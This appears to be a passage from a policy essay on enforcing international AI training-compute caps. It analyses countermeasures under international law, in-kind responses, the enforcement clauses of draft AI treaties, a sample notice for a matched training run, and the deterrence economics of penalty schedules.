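The arbitrators knew that countermeasures can escalate, and called them "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". They still thought states could use countermeasures during negotiations, especially alongside an offer to settle the dispute faster. Once a tribunal is able to act, however, states largely lose the right to start new ones.

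The International Law Commission (2001), a body of lawyers that drafts codes for the United Nations, decided that a countermeasure doesn't have to be in kind. The injured state may have no similar obligation to suspend, and some offences are so bad that no state should copy them. Requiring a response in kind would give an advantage to a state that commits acts its victim refuses to commit. But the Commission added that a response involving the same obligation, or a closely related one, is more likely to be necessary and proportionate. The law therefore gives Schelling's advice some support but doesn't require states to follow it.

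Other parts of the law fit a matched training run badly. The Commission describes countermeasures as a way to induce compliance, not to punish. If B finished its run last spring and has kept to the cap since, there is no continuing breach for A to stop. A could still press B to repair the damage, but it would have to say what repair it wanted. Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible, and training a model isn't. If other states had joined the agreement, A's run would break its promise to them as well, and B's breach wouldn't excuse that. And if B hadn't broken the agreement, A would be responsible for its own run even if it honestly believed B had.

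Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the seriousness of the breach. Before acting, the injured state should call on the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although the articles let it skip the notice for urgent steps to preserve its rights. No court could make a great power follow this procedure, but B's lawyers would recognise it. A state that skipped all of it without an emergency would look as if it had wanted an excuse.

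### Making an unlike penalty count as in kind

Whether a response resembles a breach depends partly on how people group things. Gurantz points out that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" led people to group nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together, though they differ in how they work and what armies use them for. A might similarly persuade B that chips and training runs are both "compute", so that withholding a shipment of chips seems an obvious response to an oversized run. Gurantz discusses three ways to create such an association in the context of satellites, but has doubts about each.

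A state can set a precedent by responding in the same way every time. For example, the United States could choose a standard set of targets on the ground and strike them after any attack in space, until everybody understood what such a strike meant. Gurantz rejects this because the strikes needed to set the precedent would themselves be escalatory. Under an AI agreement, A would also have to respond to several breaches to establish the pattern, and the agreement might not survive that many.

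States can also negotiate what counts as an in-kind reply. For example, a treaty could put satellites in the same legal category as certain assets on the ground. Gurantz calls this a "nonstarter" for space, but it looks more promising for AI, at least once two states are already negotiating a cap. They would be defining training, chips and compute anyway, and could add that either side may answer a breach by withholding a given number of chips. However, each government would be drafting its own punishment, and the state that buys the chips would gain little from a penalty that only the seller can impose.

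The remaining option is a long public campaign, in which a government would repeat its view for years, write it into domestic law, propose it at the United Nations and rehearse it in military exercises and diplomatic ceremonies. Gurantz thinks changing perceptions would take something like this, but he doesn't promise it would work. People have treated space as a separate realm since the first satellites, and a rival would have a strong incentive to dismiss the new category as opportunistic. An American campaign to link chip supplies with training limits would meet the same suspicion in Beijing, because Washington already restricts chips for other reasons.

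### What AI proposals say about enforcement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, has the most detailed procedure. A state with a concern notifies the other side, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the executive council can help to investigate and may call an inspection, for which the suspected state must give access within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope that this is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling. A state could easily issue a denial within five days, but that is probably too little time to check whether the denial is true.

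If the council finds a violation, it can recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's name for its harshest responses, such as sabotage and military strikes. Scher and colleagues treat them as a last resort. A state that takes one has to publish a statement of its purpose, the activities and assets it targets, and the conditions for stopping. It also has to promise to stop once those conditions hold. The statement doesn't have to include the evidence, an upper limit or an end date.

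The other members promise in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate for it. This is the sort of negotiated definition that Gurantz thought hopeless for space. It might break the cycle of retaliation if the accused state accepts that it did something wrong. A state that knows it is innocent would probably not feel bound by the promise, just as its accuser was not bound by the cap.

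The council would review every Protective Action afterwards, but the United States and China could veto these findings too. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this with a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. That would give an innocent state a better chance of a fair hearing, though it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting 14 other governments judge its AI programme.

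Both versions place a heavy burden on a state that leaves. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters. A state that wanted to race would therefore do better to stay in the agreement and describe its first big run as a reprisal. A strict exit clause may thus give B more reason to doubt a genuine reprisal.

A proposal for the United States takes nearly the opposite approach. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 specialists on how to protect AI systems, and lists a national deterrence strategy among the ten most important tasks. The government would prepare a detailed, largely classified policy for its own officials and a shorter, deliberately less specific public declaration. Outside researchers could work out which kinds of hostile act deserve which level of response,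 but Gekker and colleagues don't want a "rigid public mapping of actions to consequences".

Gekker and colleagues are concerned with the theft of models and the sabotage of data centres, not with breaches of a treaty, and vagueness suits that purpose better. Washington wants thieves to stay away and doesn't much mind if they fear a harsher response than they would get. In a reciprocal agreement, that fear is dangerous because a state that expects the worst may start racing first. Gekker and colleagues also note that American agencies can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack but find it harder to prove in public. A declared policy would have to specify what Washington does when the accused government denies responsibility.

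None of these proposals includes a matched suspension of the limit itself, and nor does Goldstein and Salib's throttling plan.

### A notice A could send

Suppose A has asked B for an explanation, found it unconvincing and decided on a matched run. On 1 August it sends B a notice, perhaps through an incident channel like the one Washington and Beijing have set up, and publishes it the same day. The notice might look like this, with invented details:

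| Part | What A could write | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alleged | Between March and May, B's laboratory trained a model with about 3×10^26 FLOP, above the cap of 10^26 | Which of B's actions A is answering | Whether A is using the run as an excuse |
| Evidence | Power records and chip logs, which suggest 2 to 4.5×10^26 FLOP | Whether A has any grounds | What A is holding back to protect its sources |
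| Clause suspended | The training cap, for one run; inspections and all other duties continue | Whether A is openly leaving the agreement | Whether A will keep its other promises in secret |
| Ceiling | 3×10^26 FLOP, on 100,000 chips in a data centre that B already inspects | How large the announced run may become | Whether A has a second run elsewhere |
| End date | The run starts on 1 September and ends by 26 November | When further training becomes a new breach | Whether A will change its mind after seeing the model |
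| Condition for ending sooner | B shows that its run never happened, or opens the records and gives up large runs for a year | What B can do about it | Whether A will accept B's proof or ask for more |

The ceiling is useful only if B can check it. B's inspectors can count chips and days more easily than arithmetic operations. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and the run achieves between 30 and 50 per cent of that, 100,000 chips working for 87 days would perform between 2.3 and 3.8×10^26 operations. So B could be fairly confident, without seeing A's code, that the run hadn't far exceeded the announced figure.

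A more cautious government would set the ceiling at the bottom of its estimate, 2×10^26. If B actually used 3×10^26, A would give up half of the excess it could claim. But A can't undo a run that proves too large, and given the WTO's experience, A should expect its estimate to err in its own favor.

A's run starts on 1 September and, at the speed assumed throughout, takes 29 days to reach the cap of 10^26 FLOP, so A could stop at the end of September without ever exceeding it. With the month's warning, the two governments have about 60 days to settle before A trains anything forbidden. The American order of 1978 had a similar gap between announcement and effect, and the dispute went to arbitration before the order applied. However, a guilty B could use those 60 days to prepare another run.

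The condition for ending the response sooner is the hardest part to write. In the air dispute, France could comply by letting the passengers off the plane. B can't untrain its model, so A has to ask for something B can still do, and B has to believe that A would accept it. A year without large training runs fits the legal idea of repairing the damage. If A demanded the deletion of every copy, B could never prove that it had complied, and would conclude that A had never meant to end its response.

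### When the schedule becomes a price list

If A and B attached a schedule of breaches and responses to their agreement, neither would have to guess what the other might do. But B could also use the schedule to judge in advance whether a breach was worth the response. If B badly wanted a larger model, it might decide to put up with a matching training run by A and go ahead.

Suppose A would catch a breach with probability 0.8, and the scheduled response would cost B $3 billion. A breach would then cost B $2.4 billion on average, and B would cheat whenever it expected to gain more than that. The schedule can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on what B would have expected without it. If B had thought that A, on catching a breach, was equally likely to do nothing or to inflict $10 billion of harm, the average cost would have been $4 billion, so the schedule makes cheating cheaper. If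 B had put the chance of that harm at only one in ten, the average cost would have been $0.8 billion, and the schedule triples it. A schedule therefore helps most when a rival expects to get away with a breach, as Hanoi might have after Washington left several attacks unanswered in 1964.

Trade lawyers have argued for years about whether retaliation is meant to make a state comply or only to restore the balance between the two sides, a question Tijmes takes up in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*. If it only restores the balance, a state that accepts the retaliation has made up for its breach and may continue it. The WTO's text suggests otherwise, since members are supposed to prefer full compliance to any amount of retaliation. But the rule that retaliation must be equivalent to the harm makes it look very much as if the purpose is only to restore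 the balance.

In the aircraft dispute, Canada said that, for the moment, it didn't intend to withdraw the subsidy. The arbitrator added 20 per cent in response, which raised the permitted retaliation from about $206 million to $248 million. An AI agreement could openly set a higher penalty for a second breach or for a refusal to repair the first. B would still know the limit of the punishment, but it couldn't keep breaching the agreement for the original penalty.

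Matched training runs are a poor way to penalize a repeat breach more heavily. If the response doubled for a second breach, A would answer another run of 3×10^26 FLOP with one of 6×10^26, and everybody would have to live with a more dangerous model. It would be safer for B's extra penalty to be idle chips, surrendered hardware or tariffs. Those penalties are easier to misread when they are unexpected, but much less so when B has signed a document that lists them.

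### If the rival doesn't believe it, or says it doesn't

Gurantz would probably doubt that A's notice could achieve much, since Russia, China and many experts did not believe the United States' explanation for shooting down a satellite in 2008. He even suggests that the United States may have been counting on China to ignore that explanation.

But Washington was denying the obvious interpretation, whereas A's notice would confirm it. The trouble would be A's promise to stop, which B can't verify for itself. Lyndon Johnson made a similar promise after the strikes of August 1964, when he said, "We still seek no wider war." Within a year American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam regularly. Hanoi would have been better informed if it had ignored his words and watched the airfields.

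Johnson gave no end date and no limit on the number of strikes, so Hanoi could not point to any later raid as a clear breach of his promise. A's notice is easier to check. If the chips are still training on 27 November, B and everyone else who read the notice will know that A has broken its word. Rules written into the agreement years earlier would be even more credible, since nobody could accuse A of inventing them for the occasion.

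B may also understand the notice and, as Gurantz warns, pretend not to. B's leaders might call the run an unprovoked breakout, either to avoid admitting their own breach or to justify a second run they already wanted. A duty to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours would stop B from claiming that it never arrived, but B could acknowledge it and still reject all of it, as Russia did with the American calculations over Hawaii.

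Pretending to be confused does less damage than real confusion. If B's leader knows that A will stop on 26 November, he or she has no reason to panic on 1 September, whatever the foreign ministry says in public. But ministries, generals and laboratories in B may hear only the public version, and some could start preparing for a race that their leader doesn't believe is coming.
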